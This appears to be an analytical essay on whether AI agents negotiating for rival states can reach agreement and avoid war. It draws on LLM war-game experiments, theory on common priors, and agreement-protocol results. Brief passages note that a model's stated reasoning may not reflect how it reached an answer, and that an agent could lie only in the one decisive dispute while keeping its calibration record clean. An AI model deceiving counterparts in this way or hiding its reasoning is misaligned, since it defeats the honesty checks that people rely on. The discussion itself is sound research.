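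*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) is closer to the case in which either side can start a war. Two copies of a model repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. For each agent, the outcomes from best to worst are attacking an opponent that does nothing, peace, both sides attacking, and being attacked while doing nothing. Across four models and 80 games, 65% of games ended in conflict, compared with 42.5% when the agents could send public messages.

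Neither agent has private information about its strength, so these attacks do not show a failure to learn from the opponent. Agents could read messages only from the second round onward, but nearly all the wars began in the first round, whether or not messages were allowed. Most of the reduction in wars from allowing messages must therefore have come from agents that held back before reading any, perhaps because they expected to be able to communicate later.

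### Refused peace offers in *Age of LLM*

In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 language models play a war game in pairs. Each model tries to destroy the other's base on a small map where it can see only the areas near its own units and buildings. It can attack with tanks or collect enough uranium to launch a nuclear weapon, and the amount of uranium it has is always hidden from its opponent. The models can also exchange messages, propose peace or a ceasefire, and issue ultimatums demanding surrender.

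Over 54 matches, the models accepted only 1 of 14 peace proposals, 3 of 46 ceasefires and 3 of 59 ultimatums. A nuclear launch decided 46 of the matches. The scoring gives the models good reasons to refuse, so their refusals are not necessarily a sign of extreme mutual optimism.

A win is worth 3 points, a peace agreement gives each side 1, and defeat and mutual destruction are worth 0. Fighting to a win produces 3 points in total and peace produces 2, whereas in the bargaining model war destroys part of the prize. A model maximizing its expected points should accept peace only if it estimates its chance of winning at below 1/3. If the two sides agree on the odds, both should accept peace only if they put the chance that neither would win above 1/3. None of the 54 matches ended in mutual destruction.

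A peace offer can also suggest weakness, if a side should propose peace only when it expects to lose. An opponent that draws this inference has even more reason to refuse, so some of the refusals might show that the models did learn from the other side's willingness.

The only accepted proposal came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had 24 of the 25 units of uranium it needed to launch. It told its opponent, GLM 5.2, that it had 25 and demanded that it accept peace or face defeat. GLM 5.2, which had only 11 units, accepted. One point was better for GLM 5.2 than a probable loss, but it is harder to explain why DeepSeek made the offer when it seems to have been close to winning 3 points.

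The other proposals have drawbacks too. A ceasefire stops tank attacks for three turns but still allows a nuclear launch, although the launch needs 6 more units of uranium. A side that accepts gives up its best chance of destroying the enemy's launch site. Surrendering to an ultimatum is worth half a point, so a model should refuse if it thinks it has more than a one-in-six chance of winning.

The models could learn little from the decision to launch, either. A launch was secret until it took effect at the end of the turn, and the loser had no warning in any of the 46 nuclear matches. Ricci therefore attributes the absence of retaliation mainly to the game's rules.

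The evidence is clearer that the models sometimes lost track of hidden facts. The game rejected 5.6% of their actions as illegal, and about 58% of those involved errors such as targeting a place the model could not see or ordering a unit it no longer had. But these mistakes are about the state of the map, and do not show whether a model understood what an opponent's offer revealed. The matches also used several versions of the rules, uneven pairings, and a prompt that included some tactical advice.

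### The missing no-trade test

No published experiment appears to have tested language models in a no-trade or betting game like Søvik's, although one may exist in this fast-growing literature. The auction results suggest that some models would make the mistake, but they do not show how often a model would agree to a fight it should refuse.

The two-type example could test this directly. An experimenter could tell a model that it is strong, give it the odds and costs, and change only the rule for starting a war. A model that reasons correctly should settle when war requires both sides' consent and attack when either side can start it. A fully cursed model would choose war under both rules. As in Søvik's second version, the experimenter could charge a small fee for choosing war when the opponent settles, so that a model would not choose war merely because it expected the opponent to refuse.

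The experimenter could then repeat the mutual-consent version but show the model its opponent's choice before it decides. If the model chose war when that choice was hidden but settled after seeing that its opponent was willing to fight, it would have the same difficulty with hypothetical events as the people in Esponda and Vespa's election experiment.

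## Whether AI agents share a prior, and what follows if they do not

Careful reasoning about an opponent's willingness to fight rules out war by mutual consent only if the two sides started from the same prior. With different priors, two strong sides may fight even when each knows exactly what the other believes. Economists have argued for decades about whether rational people can have different priors. The question is more concrete for AI agents, because developers know a good deal about where their agents' initial beliefs came from.

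### The dispute over common priors

Harsanyi and Aumann held that differences in belief should come from differences in information. On this view, information includes everything a person has learned, including through their education and culture. Without any of it, two rational people would have no basis for assigning different odds. Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, quotes Aumann's remark that most economic work on differing information assumes a common prior, explicitly or implicitly.

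In Leonard Savage's theory of decisions under uncertainty, each person has both a utility function and a set of probabilities. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people differ in their tastes without asking for a reason, but not in their probabilities. Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that people may never have had a prior without also having information. Observers usually see only posteriors, and some combinations of posteriors could not have come from any common prior. Hellman and Dov Samet found that the combinations consistent with a common prior are rare in a precise mathematical sense. But their result is about all possible combinations, and the posteriors of two people who learned from the same sources are hardly a random draw from these.

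Gul's objection is weaker for an AI agent because a developer can save a copy of the model before it reads anything about a particular dispute. The saved copy's estimates can serve as the agent's prior. Those estimates already reflect training, however, so two models' priors may differ because the models learned different facts or because they drew different conclusions from the same ones.

### Whether an agent can favor its own prior

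Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks what an agent should think about how it came to have its prior. He imagines an earlier version of each agent that does not yet know which priors the agents will receive. This earlier version has a "pre-prior", which covers both the state of the world and the priors. Hanson's condition, pre-rationality, requires an agent's prior to equal its pre-prior after an update on which priors everyone received:

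(A's pre-prior for event E, given that the priors are p_A and p_B) = p_A(E)

Different agents may have different pre-priors. The condition only requires each agent's own beliefs to fit together.

Suppose that both sides are strong, and that A's prior gives A a 0.65 probability of winning while B's prior gives A 0.35. Suppose A also thinks that the two sides could just as easily have received each other's priors, regardless of who would win. Learning which side received which prior then tells A nothing about who will win, so A's pre-prior must give A the same probability of winning under either assignment. But pre-rationality requires that probability to be 0.65 if A received the higher figure and 0.35 if A received the lower one. A must therefore either give up its figure or believe that its prior is better connected to the truth than B's.

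Hanson's main example is a pair of astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If they attribute the disagreement to their priors, each must believe that his own prior would have favored a smaller universe only if a smaller universe really was more likely. He must also believe that his colleague's prior is connected to that likelihood only through its correlation with his own. Ordinary genetics does not support these beliefs. If optimism were hereditary, chance would determine whether you or your sister inherited the gene for it, regardless of whether optimism was justified.

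An AI agent could apply this reasoning to its own training record. Suppose a developer trains two models on the same data with different random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. A seed has no connection to the strength of any army. If one model forecasts 0.65 but would have forecast 0.35 with the other seed, then by Hanson's argument it has no reason to keep its own figure. It should use one that does not depend on the seed, such as the average over many seeds. Although no one can repeat a person's upbringing, the developer could estimate this average by training more models.

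The same applies to fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task or a customer) if the developer rewarded confident assessments of its own country's forces. Better military records in the training data give a side a real reason to trust its own model's estimate, but Hanson would count those records as information, which the two sides could in principle share. Rival developers may also sincerely disagree about whose training methods produce better forecasts. Hanson's argument allows such a disagreement, and the models' past accuracy would help to settle it.

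The weak point is pre-rationality. The LessWrong post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes it as treating the details of one's creation like an update, and calls the argument worth careful thought but not clearly right. An agent might reasonably believe that a careless developer would have given it foolish beliefs, yet pre-rationality would require it to regard those beliefs as correct in the situation where it had them. If the agent instead says that it would have been wrong, swapping the priors no longer leads to a contradiction, and A may keep its 0.65. A would still have to explain why it happened to receive the good prior and B the bad one.

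### How far apart priors can be

*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects the claim, sometimes used by economists to defend the common prior, that anything can happen without one. Hellman measures how far two agents are from sharing a prior. For each agent, he takes the set of priors that could have produced its posteriors, then finds the closest pair with one prior from each set. The prior distance is half the sum, over all states, of the absolute differences between the probabilities these two priors assign. It ranges from 0, when the agents could share a prior, to 1.

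Hellman proves that if the agents' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, they differ by at most the prior distance. An extension of Aumann's proof shows why. If A's posterior is q throughout a block, every prior that A could have started from also gives the event a probability of q in that block. Likewise, if B's posterior is r throughout the block, every prior that B could have started from gives the event a probability of r there. Two distributions at a distance of ε differ by at most ε on any event, so q and r are at most ε apart.

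In the two-type example, the two sides lose a total of 0.20 by fighting, so a prior distance of up to 0.20 leaves a settlement range once the estimates are common knowledge. Two strong sides could each overrate their chance of beating the other by 0.10 and still settle. Hellman makes a similar point about betting, where a large enough fee stops two people with slightly different priors from making a bet they would both otherwise accept.

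However, the prior distance depends on which cases remain possible. Suppose the sides disagree only about a war between two strong sides, in which each gives itself a 0.65 chance of winning. Before they learn anything about each other, all four combinations of types belong to one block, and the prior distance is 0.075 because the disagreement affects a quarter of the cases. Once it is common knowledge that both are strong, that case is the whole block, and the distance is 0.30. Hellman finds that the distance shrinks as agents receive more information, but his main analysis assumes that the states still form a single block. Two AI agents could therefore give nearly identical forecasts on thousands of test questions and still disagree widely about the dispute that matters.

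Even a small difference in priors can cause a war if the sides don't know about it. Suppose both know that they are strong, and A thinks the odds are even while B gives itself a 0.65 chance of winning. A wrongly assumes that B shares its prior, so it makes a final offer of 0.40, which is what it thinks B expects from war. But B expects 0.55 from war, so it fights. If A had known B's prior, it would have offered 0.55 and kept 0.45, more than the 0.40 it expects from war.

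### War between sides with different priors

Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, modeled two nations that keep bargaining while they fight. The war is a random walk in which each battle moves one side a step closer to total defeat, and the nations start with different priors about who would eventually prevail. In this model, a later dispute is less likely to turn violent after a long war than after a short one. If it does, the new war tends to be shorter when the previous one was longer and costlier. This makes sense if both nations learn from every battle, because after a long war they disagree less about who would prevail.

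A calculation shows how much fighting it might take to bring two agents' estimates closer together. Suppose agent A's prior is equivalent to having seen 20 battles and won 13 of them, while agent B's is equivalent to having seen A win 7 of 20. Their estimates of A's chance of winning the next battle are 0.65 and 0.35. After n real battles, the gap between their estimates is 6/(20 + n), regardless of who won them. It falls to 0.20 after 10 battles and to 0.10 after 40. If each prior were equivalent to 200 battles instead, with the same initial estimates, the gap would take 100 battles to fall to 0.20.

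Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that Smith and Stam did not need different priors. Smith and Stam's example was two countries that watch a new weapon in someone else's war and come to different conclusions about it. Fey and Ramsay showed that this can happen with a common prior. One of their examples has six equally likely states. Country A would win a war only in states 1 and 2, and the true state is 2. A's information leaves states 2, 5 and 6, and B's leaves 2, 3 and 5, so both put A's chance of winning at 1/3. When both learn that the state is not 3, A's estimate stays at 1/3 but B's rises to 1/2.

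They also charged that explaining wars by different priors is close to a tautology, like saying that nations fight because they like to. They asked where a difference in priors comes from, if not from education, culture or experience. Smith and Stam answered in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (2006) that their approach was useful for their question, which was how rational actors who disagree might settle their differences by fighting.

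Exchanging estimates has different effects under the two explanations. In Fey and Ramsay's example, B would say 1/2 only if it knew that the state was 2 or 5, so A can rule out state 6 and move its own estimate to 1/2. If the disagreement had come from different priors that both sides already knew, neither side would have changed its estimate. The charge of tautology is weaker against AI agents, because their developers can point to a random seed or a fine-tuning run that produced the difference in priors and has nothing to do with information about the war.

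### Waiting to be proved right

Lawsuits raise the same problem, since a plaintiff and a defendant may both expect to win in court. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010) shows that the standard condition for a trial matches the condition for an empty settlement range, with legal costs in place of the costs of war.

The result can change when the parties bargain over several rounds and are optimistic about their bargaining power. Yildiz's *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* starts with two people dividing a dollar that is worth $1 today, $0.70 tomorrow and nothing after that. Suppose each is certain that they will be the one to make tomorrow's offer. The other person would have to accept anything, so each expects to take the whole $0.70. Each therefore wants at least $0.70 today, and they cannot agree because there is only $1 to divide.

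Suppose instead that they have four days, the dollar loses 30% of its value each day, and each side is always certain it will make all the remaining offers. They would fail to agree on day 3 for the same reason as before. On day 2, waiting until day 4 is worth 0.49 of the dollar to each side. Those amounts total 0.98, so the two sides would settle, and whoever made the offer would keep 0.51. On day 1, each side expects to make the day 2 offer, but 0.51 tomorrow is worth only about 0.36 today. They therefore agree immediately, although they are just as optimistic as in the two-day version.

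Yildiz proves that if both parties know they will remain optimistic for long enough, they settle at once. He warns that this applies only to optimism about shares in a future agreement. Someone who is optimistic about an alternative to agreement, such as war, may hold out for it however long the other side's optimism lasts. The two-day logic also applies when there is a deadline, and the parties may lose about half the prize by waiting for the deadline.

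Learning can also delay a settlement. Someone who is sure their position is stronger expects new evidence to confirm it, so Yildiz shows that each side may wait for the evidence to persuade the other. They settle once learning becomes too slow to justify more waiting, by which time they may have lost about 17% of the prize. Two AI agents with different priors might reject a settlement before a weapons test because each is confident that the result will favor it.

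### Why a new kind of conflict supplies little evidence

Shared evidence eventually removes the effect of different priors if neither side has ruled out the truth, both agree on how likely each observation would be under each hypothesis, and there are enough observations. The last two conditions may not hold for a new kind of war. If A thinks that military exercises predict performance in battle and B thinks they do not, then when A wins an exercise, A will raise its estimate of A's chance of winning a war and B will not change its estimate.

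Two agents may have read the same histories of thousands of wars. Those wars are evidence about a conflict between AI-run forces only to the extent that they resemble it, and the agents' assumptions about resemblance are part of their priors. The agents could get direct evidence only by fighting, which they are trying to avoid.

Private information is easier to deal with than different priors because negotiation can reveal it. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, modeled a war between sides with private information about their strength and found that making and rejecting offers reveals more than battles do. If the sides differ only in their priors and each knows the other's prior, an offer reveals nothing about who would win.

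### What a prior is for a language model

In *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Konigsberg concludes that the common prior "fails trivially" for any two distinct language models. He argues that the nearest thing to a model's prior is its weights, which depend on architecture, random seed and fine-tuning as well as training data, so two models trained on identical text will still give somewhat different probabilities. His conclusion is true if the priors must match exactly, but by Hellman's result the size of the difference is what matters for war. People often assume that models share something like a common prior because they learned from much of the same internet text. That overlap probably keeps many of their estimates close together, but it doesn't guarantee this for any particular dispute.

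Separate copies of one model come closest to sharing a prior, because they have the same weights and so the same probability of giving each answer to a given prompt. But copies that work for rival states will have different prompts. If one copy's prompt includes a report on troop numbers, that report is private information. An instruction to act as a bold adviser contains no facts about the war, but it might still raise the model's estimate of its state's chance of winning, as a different prior would. Fine-tuning a shared base model for rival customers could act like private information if it teaches the model facts, or like a different prior if it only makes the model more confident.

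Konigsberg adds that a model may contradict itself when someone rewords a question. Copies of the same model can therefore disagree if they are asked differently worded questions. Suppose a model tends to favor whichever side the question mentions, so that it answers 0.65 whether asked for A's chance of winning or B's. If A and B each consult a copy about their own chances, the two estimates of A's chance will differ by 0.30, although the copies share all their weights and neither has private information. Asking one copy both questions would expose the problem, because the answers would add up to 1.3.

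### Whether a different answer is evidence

Konigsberg mainly argues that Aumann's theorem does not apply to language models because they have no beliefs. A model's output is a random sample from a distribution over strings of text. A model may write that the chance of rain is 70% because those words are a likely continuation of the prompt, without having assigned rain a probability of 0.7. Two runs of one model on the same prompt have exactly the same information, so their disagreement is only noise, unlike disagreement between Aumann's agents. Two different models may disagree because training gave them different ways of turning questions into answers. Konigsberg argues that in both cases the disagreement is evidence about the models and not about the world.

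This is right about repeated runs on the same prompt. If a model outputs 0.62 and its copy outputs 0.68, the second number gives the model only information it could have gotten by answering again. It is also mostly right about differences caused by random seeds. Here Konigsberg's argument supports Hanson's, since an agent has no reason to favor a quirk of its own training that has no connection to the world.

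The argument fails when the copies have read different documents. In the two-type example, if each side's copy has read an accurate report on that side's forces, its estimate reveals the side's type, just as a human analyst's would. Aumann's proof requires each agent's estimate to be the correct conditional probability given its information. The agent does not need a stake in the outcome or a view of the world, both of which Konigsberg includes in his account of belief.

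Random sampling weakens such evidence but does not eliminate it. Suppose each side knows its own type, but its copy announces the figure for the wrong type 20% of the time. If both sides are strong and both announcements are correct, A gives B a 0.8 chance of being strong and puts its own chance of winning at 0.56, while B puts A's chance at 0.44. The gap of 0.12 is small enough for a settlement range to exist. A range would still exist if announcements were right only two-thirds of the time.

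A model's answer can also be evidence of facts it learned in training. Suppose one model's training data included test results for a new missile and another's did not. If the first model would have answered differently had the tests failed, its answer is evidence about the missile, whether the results reached it through its weights or its prompt. Konigsberg instead treats a difference in training data as a difference between functions, on the grounds that neither model has observed anything about the question at hand. Yet he compares a model's internal representations to a thermometer, which tracks the temperature without believing anything, and we can still learn the temperature from it.

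Konigsberg has a stronger point about the link between a model's internal representations and what it writes. Fine-tuning can train a model to give answers that differ from those its representations would support, and its written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. This reduces how much an opponent can infer from a forecast. The size of the reduction has to be measured for each model, and Konigsberg reports no such measurements.

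One response is to set aside the question of belief and require only that a model's forecasts be coherent and calibrated. Coherent forecasts obey the rules of probability, and forecasts are calibrated when events given, say, a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Konigsberg allows for this response, saying that systems with calibrated Bayesian estimates may need separate treatment, and some agreement results use calibration in place of a common prior. In the two-type example, a model that gives every strong side 0.65 is calibrated, because strong sides win 65% of their wars on average.

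But a model that gives every side a 0.5 chance of winning is calibrated too, and its opponent would learn nothing from its forecasts. Calibration is also an average over many questions, so a model could have an excellent record and still overrate its own side in wars between two strong opponents, if only a tiny share of the questions were about such wars.

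## How much communication and computation agreement takes

Two agents that share a prior and never lie could still fail to agree if agreement took too many messages or too much calculation. Approximate agreement is enough for peace, provided their estimates differ by no more than the combined costs of war, c_A + c_B, which are 0.20 in the two-type example. If war cost each side only 0.01, as a short clash between unmanned forces might, the estimates would have to be within 0.02 of each other. Lower costs of war therefore require closer agreement, although they also mean less damage if the talks fail.

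In the example, two strong sides agree completely once both have honestly announced their estimates, but one announcement may be enough to make a settlement possible. After A announces, B puts A's chance of winning at 0.5 while A still puts it at 0.65, a gap of 0.15. If war costs 0.20 in total, both sides prefer any share for A between 0.55 and 0.60 to fighting. If war costs 0.02, no such range exists until B replies.

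Real agents would know far more than one fact each. If each held n bits of relevant knowledge, telling each other everything would take 2n bits, which could be enormous. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that this does not explain why honest, rational people disagree, at least for agents with a common prior, although Aaronson suspected at first that it did.

### Why disagreement runs out

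In Aaronson's basic protocol, two honest agents take turns announcing their estimates, as in the dialogues of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis. They aim to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ over their common prior. Aaronson proved that this takes at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much each agent knows.

The proof follows one quantity, the average of an agent's squared estimate over all the states. An agent that knows nothing gives the same estimate in every state, so this average is low. It rises as the agent learns more and its estimates spread out. In the two-type example it changes as follows:

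| Whose estimate of A's chance | Both strong | Only A strong | Only B strong | Both weak | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's, before any message | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2725 |
| B's, after hearing A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.2950 |
| A's, after hearing B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.2950 |

When A says 0.65, B moves to either 0.5 or 0.8, which average 0.65. B's new estimates always average to the figure A announced, because B now knows that figure as well as its own type. Spreading numbers around a fixed average raises their average square by the average squared distance they move. Here each of B's estimates is 0.15 from A's, so the average square rises by 0.15², or 0.0225.

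The same step works in any conversation. If the listener's new estimate still differs from the speaker's by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average square has risen by more than δε². The listener then speaks, and any disagreement that remains after that message raises it again. Since no estimate can exceed 1, neither can the average square, so the agents can exchange at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

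Computer scientists usually describe this limit as "of order 1/(δε²)", which leaves out any constant that multiplies it. The constant is 1 when agents announce exact estimates, but an exact estimate may have endless digits. Aaronson therefore also studied two-bit messages. The agents imagine an onlooker who hears the whole conversation but has no private information, and each says only whether its own estimate is well above the onlooker's, well below it, or close to it. The limit is still of order 1/(δε²), but the constant in the proof is 3,072, which Aaronson made no attempt to reduce. For δ = 0.05, the two limits are:

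| Total cost of war (ε) | Most messages, exact estimates | Most messages, two bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 500 | About 1.5 million |
| 0.02 | 50,000 | About 154 million |

The comparison between rows is more reliable than any single number in the table, because a war that costs a tenth as much raises the limit a hundredfold, whatever the constant. The limits are also worst cases. Two strong sides in the two-type example need only two of the short messages. The onlooker's estimate starts at 0.5, so A says "high", which moves it to 0.65. B, whose own estimate is now 0.5, says "low", and everyone ends at 0.5.

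### How long the conversation might really be

Aaronson looked for cases in which agents would need close to the limit. In one, two agents, A and B, each know a list of facts, most of which matter only in combination with facts on the other's list. A's first announcement removes one disagreement but makes B's first fact relevant, so B's estimate moves away from A's again. B's reply then has the same effect on A's estimate. As ε shrinks, this exchange takes almost 1/ε² messages. At ε = 0.02, however, Aaronson's formula gives fewer than ten messages, far below 50,000.

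Agents can agree quickly even when one protocol is slow. In the same case, they could agree after one message each if they sent their facts in a batch and mixed in more and more random noise towards the end of the list. The last facts would then reveal too little to create a large new disagreement. The only limit Aaronson could prove for every possible protocol is that some problems require a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. By that argument, each agent must send about four bits when ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05.

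The limit on communication rises with the number of agents. If N agents can each talk only to certain others, the limit is of order Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps a message needs to get from one agent to another. For ten allies who all talk directly, d is 1. If each could send messages only to the next in a ring, d would be 9 and the limit would be 81 times as high.

The failure probability δ matters more for war than these message counts do, because it is an average over the prior and the failures may all fall in the same kind of case. In the two-type example, both sides are strong a quarter of the time, so a guarantee with δ = 0.25 would allow them to disagree widely every time that happened. Even a 5% failure rate could be concentrated in the rare crises that lead to war, and if the common prior matches reality poorly, those crises may not be rare. Aaronson conjectured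 that for some problems, agents who wanted to be sure of agreeing in every state would have to exchange a number of bits proportional to n, which the theorem lets them avoid if they accept some chance of failure.

The estimates are also guaranteed only to come close at some point. Aaronson notes that two agents can nearly agree for many rounds and then disagree sharply after the next message. Rivals' estimates would need to stay close if they had to keep choosing peace, but not if they could sign a binding settlement as soon as the estimates were close enough.

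### What it costs to work out each message

Each estimate in these conversations is an average over every state that fits the agent's own information and everything both agents have said. Ten thousand yes-or-no facts allow 2^10,000 possible states, so no agent could calculate the average directly. Aaronson assumed only that agents can work out the quantity of interest in any one fully described state and can draw random states that fit what either agent knew at the start. A military AI might use a battle simulator for the first task and a generator of plausible enemy forces for the second.

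An agent with these tools could estimate its average from a sample, but a small error might change its message. Suppose it should say "high" if its average is above 0.55, and the exact average is 0.5500001. Even with a huge sample, its estimate might fall below 0.55. It would then say "medium", and the listener would draw the wrong inference. Aaronson has both agents add random noise to the figures they announce. An estimate that is slightly off then produces almost the same range of messages as the exact average, and the limit on the number of messages only doubles, to 2/(δε²). The messages are still honest because the noise is part of the agreed protocol.

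Interpreting the replies takes the most computation. To learn from B's message, A has to consider many things that B might know. For each of these, A has to consider what B would have thought A might know, and so on, with one more level for every message. If A draws K samples at each level and the conversation lasts R messages, A needs about K^R samples.

If the agents take enough samples, even a referee with unlimited computing power who sees both agents' information and their whole conversation could hardly tell them from perfect Bayesians. Aaronson set this strict standard because agreement alone is too easy to reach. Two agents that ignored their evidence and always said 0.5 would agree at once.

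The number of samples grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶) but does not depend on n. If ε and δ are both 1/2, the procedure uses the two tools more than 2^36,864 times, and Aaronson concedes that it is "still not practical". Reducing ε to 0.2 and δ to 0.05 would multiply that exponent by about 250,000.

This is the computation that one procedure takes, and another might take much less. Aaronson's agents cannot directly sample states that fit the conversation so far, so they draw a vast number of states and keep the few that fit. He expected real agents to be able to sample at least somewhat more selectively, and he conjectured that a better analysis would reduce the exponent.

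### Calibration in place of Bayesian reasoning

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replaced Bayesian reasoning with a weaker condition that ordinary algorithms can meet. In their motivating example, a doctor and a diagnostic model see different information about each patient. On each of many days, the two take turns predicting an outcome until their predictions are within ε of each other. They then learn the actual outcome before moving to the next case.

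The condition is called conversation calibration. Suppose that on 100 days A predicts 0.7 and B replies with 0.5. B meets the condition if the event happens on 50 of those days, and if its replies are equally reliable for every other pair of predictions and in every round in which it speaks. A perfect Bayesian's predictions would be right on average given the entire conversation so far, but conversation calibration only requires an agent's predictions to be right on average given the prediction itself and the one it replies to. Two predictions rounded to the nearest tenth can form only 121 combinations, so an algorithm can record its errors in each and correct them. Collina and colleagues show how to convert any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever it talks to.

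An argument much like Aaronson's limits the length of the conversation. On the 100 days above, the average squared error is 0.29 for A's predictions and 0.25 for B's. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the gap between 0.7 and 0.5. Each time a calibrated agent replies with a prediction more than ε from the last one, the average squared error falls by more than ε². Because the error cannot fall below zero, long disagreements must be rare. Over enough days, the two agents come within ε of each other after at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This is the same limit as Aaronson's, but it doesn't require a common prior or an impossible amount of computation.

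They lose the guarantee for any single conversation. The result applies to a long series of cases in which both agents eventually see the outcome, and two states do not fight enough wars with each other to calibrate their agents' forecasts. The agents could practice on military exercises or border incidents, but a good record on those might not carry over to a war. Collina and colleagues recover a guarantee for a single conversation, but only for Bayesian agents with a common prior.

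Because the condition here applies to the figures the agents announce, each agent can check the other's honesty by comparing its past announcements with what happened. This check would catch an agent that lied constantly, but a lie told only in the one dispute that mattered would barely affect the agent's record.

Collina and colleagues also let the two parties announce the action they recommend instead of a probability. They then need at most about 1/(δε) rounds before each considers the other's recommendation nearly as good as its own, where ε is now the largest acceptable loss in payoff. At δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, that is 1,000 rounds instead of 50,000. But both parties have to judge actions by the same payoffs, so this would suit a government and its AI adviser better than two rivals, who want different divisions of the prize.

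Their result for larger groups may be more useful in a dispute. It holds if one party is calibrated with each of the others and each of them is calibrated with that party, even if the others are not calibrated with one another. A mediator could fill this role if the sides reported to it honestly.

### Many questions and no common prior

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents who must agree on M separate quantities, starting from different priors. The agents are people and AI systems, and the quantities stand for what people want from each task. The same framework could describe states negotiating over several territories at once. For each quantity, the agents' estimates must come within ε of each other except with probability δ, and all of them report honestly. If D is the largest number of possible states in any task, Nayebi gives an upper limit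 on the number of messages of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

For two agents and one quantity, this reduces to D + 1/(ε²δ²). The first term is for finding a common prior, and the second is for reaching agreement once the agents have one. Thirty uncertain yes-or-no facts give about a billion states, so D could be enormous. Aaronson's limit has no D term because his agents share a prior from the start.

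Nayebi's agents find a common prior by exchanging messages that split the cells of their information partitions. Hellman and Samet had shown that once the cells are small enough, any posteriors the agents hold could have come from a common prior. With two agents, this happens when their total number of cells equals the number of states plus the number of blocks. In the two-type example, each side starts with two cells, for a total of four, but they need five because there are four states and one block. After A reveals its strength, B can tell all four states apart, so B has four cells and A still has two. There are now two blocks, so the total of six equals the number of states plus blocks.

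This method works only if the agents have private information left to reveal. Suppose both sides are known to be strong and only the winner is uncertain. A's prior gives A a 0.65 chance of winning, B's prior gives A a 0.35 chance, and neither side has information that distinguishes the two outcomes. Nothing either side says can then change the other's estimate, so the estimates stay 0.30 apart however long they talk. Nayebi argues that while agents disagree, one of them will eventually receive a message that surprises it. But in this example, agents that know each other's priors can predict every message. The upper limit therefore appears to need a further assumption about how much private information the agents have.

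Nayebi also proves a lower bound on communication, of order MN² log(1/ε) bits. The proof uses an example with a uniform common prior, so it does not show that different priors make agreement slower. The bound implies that agreeing on exponentially many separate questions takes exponentially many bits, which is a problem for anyone hoping to align an AI system on every possible task. For two rivals with one prize, the bound is only a few bits.

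The N² in this limit is also doubtful. Nayebi gets it by adding up the bits that every pair of agents needs, but one message can serve many pairs. The quantity in the example is the sum of one number from each agent. If every agent sent its rounded number to a central agent, which sent back the total, about 2N messages would be enough.

Nayebi also shows that agents with limited computing power and noisy messages can still agree with high probability, but the time the procedure takes grows exponentially with the number of states, tasks or agents.

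### When it is quicker to send the evidence

Exchanging estimates is only one way to share information. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (August 2026), Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues study what agents should say to make a good decision together. Two agents each make a private observation, and a third person acts on what they report. All three receive the same reward, so nobody has a reason to lie.

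In the two-type example, the third person could be a mediator who wants only to prevent war. Each side sends one bit, saying whether it is strong. The mediator can then propose that A receive a share of the prize equal to its chance of winning given both types, which is 0.5, 0.8 or 0.2. War would leave each side with 0.1 less on average than the proposal, so both should accept. If the two bits are true, a longer conversation would achieve nothing more.

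In larger problems, a short message of this kind may exist but be hard to find, because there are so many ways to assign messages to observations. Bedaywi and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a fairly short protocol whenever a very short one exists. If the shortest protocol for a given reward takes c bits, the one the algorithm finds comes within ε of that reward, using a number of bits that grows exponentially with c but does not depend on the number of possible observations.

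Much of this growth is probably unavoidable. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfect protocol with fewer than 2^(c−2) bits unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. This threshold is 256 bits when c is 10 and about 262,000 bits when c is 20.

They also compare their method with exchanging opinions until the agents agree. Quick agreement may not last, and it may produce a poor decision. They therefore define "lasting agreement" as the point after which further exchanges would never change the agreed action. In some problems where a very short protocol exists, reaching that point takes a number of steps proportional to the number of possible observations. With a million possible observations, that could mean about a million steps, although an agent could describe its observation fully in 20 bits.

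This may be the most practical of the communication results for AI agents. Software can send and read large files easily, so two honest agents would have little reason to exchange thousands of rounds of estimates when they could share the evidence. Rivals may refuse to share it even when the file is short, because evidence of an army's strength may also show how to attack that army.

### Two agents simulating the same battle

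Two agents who have exchanged all their evidence might still disagree because they reasoned about it differently. Hanson studied this in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003). A Bayesian wannabe is an agent that wants to reason as a perfect Bayesian but lacks the computing power, so its estimates contain errors. Hanson allowed these errors to vary from state to state in any way. He assumed that the agents have a common prior and that both accept that their estimates satisfy certain easily checked consistency conditions.

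Hanson found that such agents can agree to disagree about something only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. An agent's average error is how far its estimates are from the correct ones, averaged over all the states. It does not depend on which state is true, so in principle the agents could calculate it without any private information. In an earlier version of the argument, in *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, Hanson compared this to two agents who have the same information and fully know each other's method, yet always calculate different values for the same mathematical constant.

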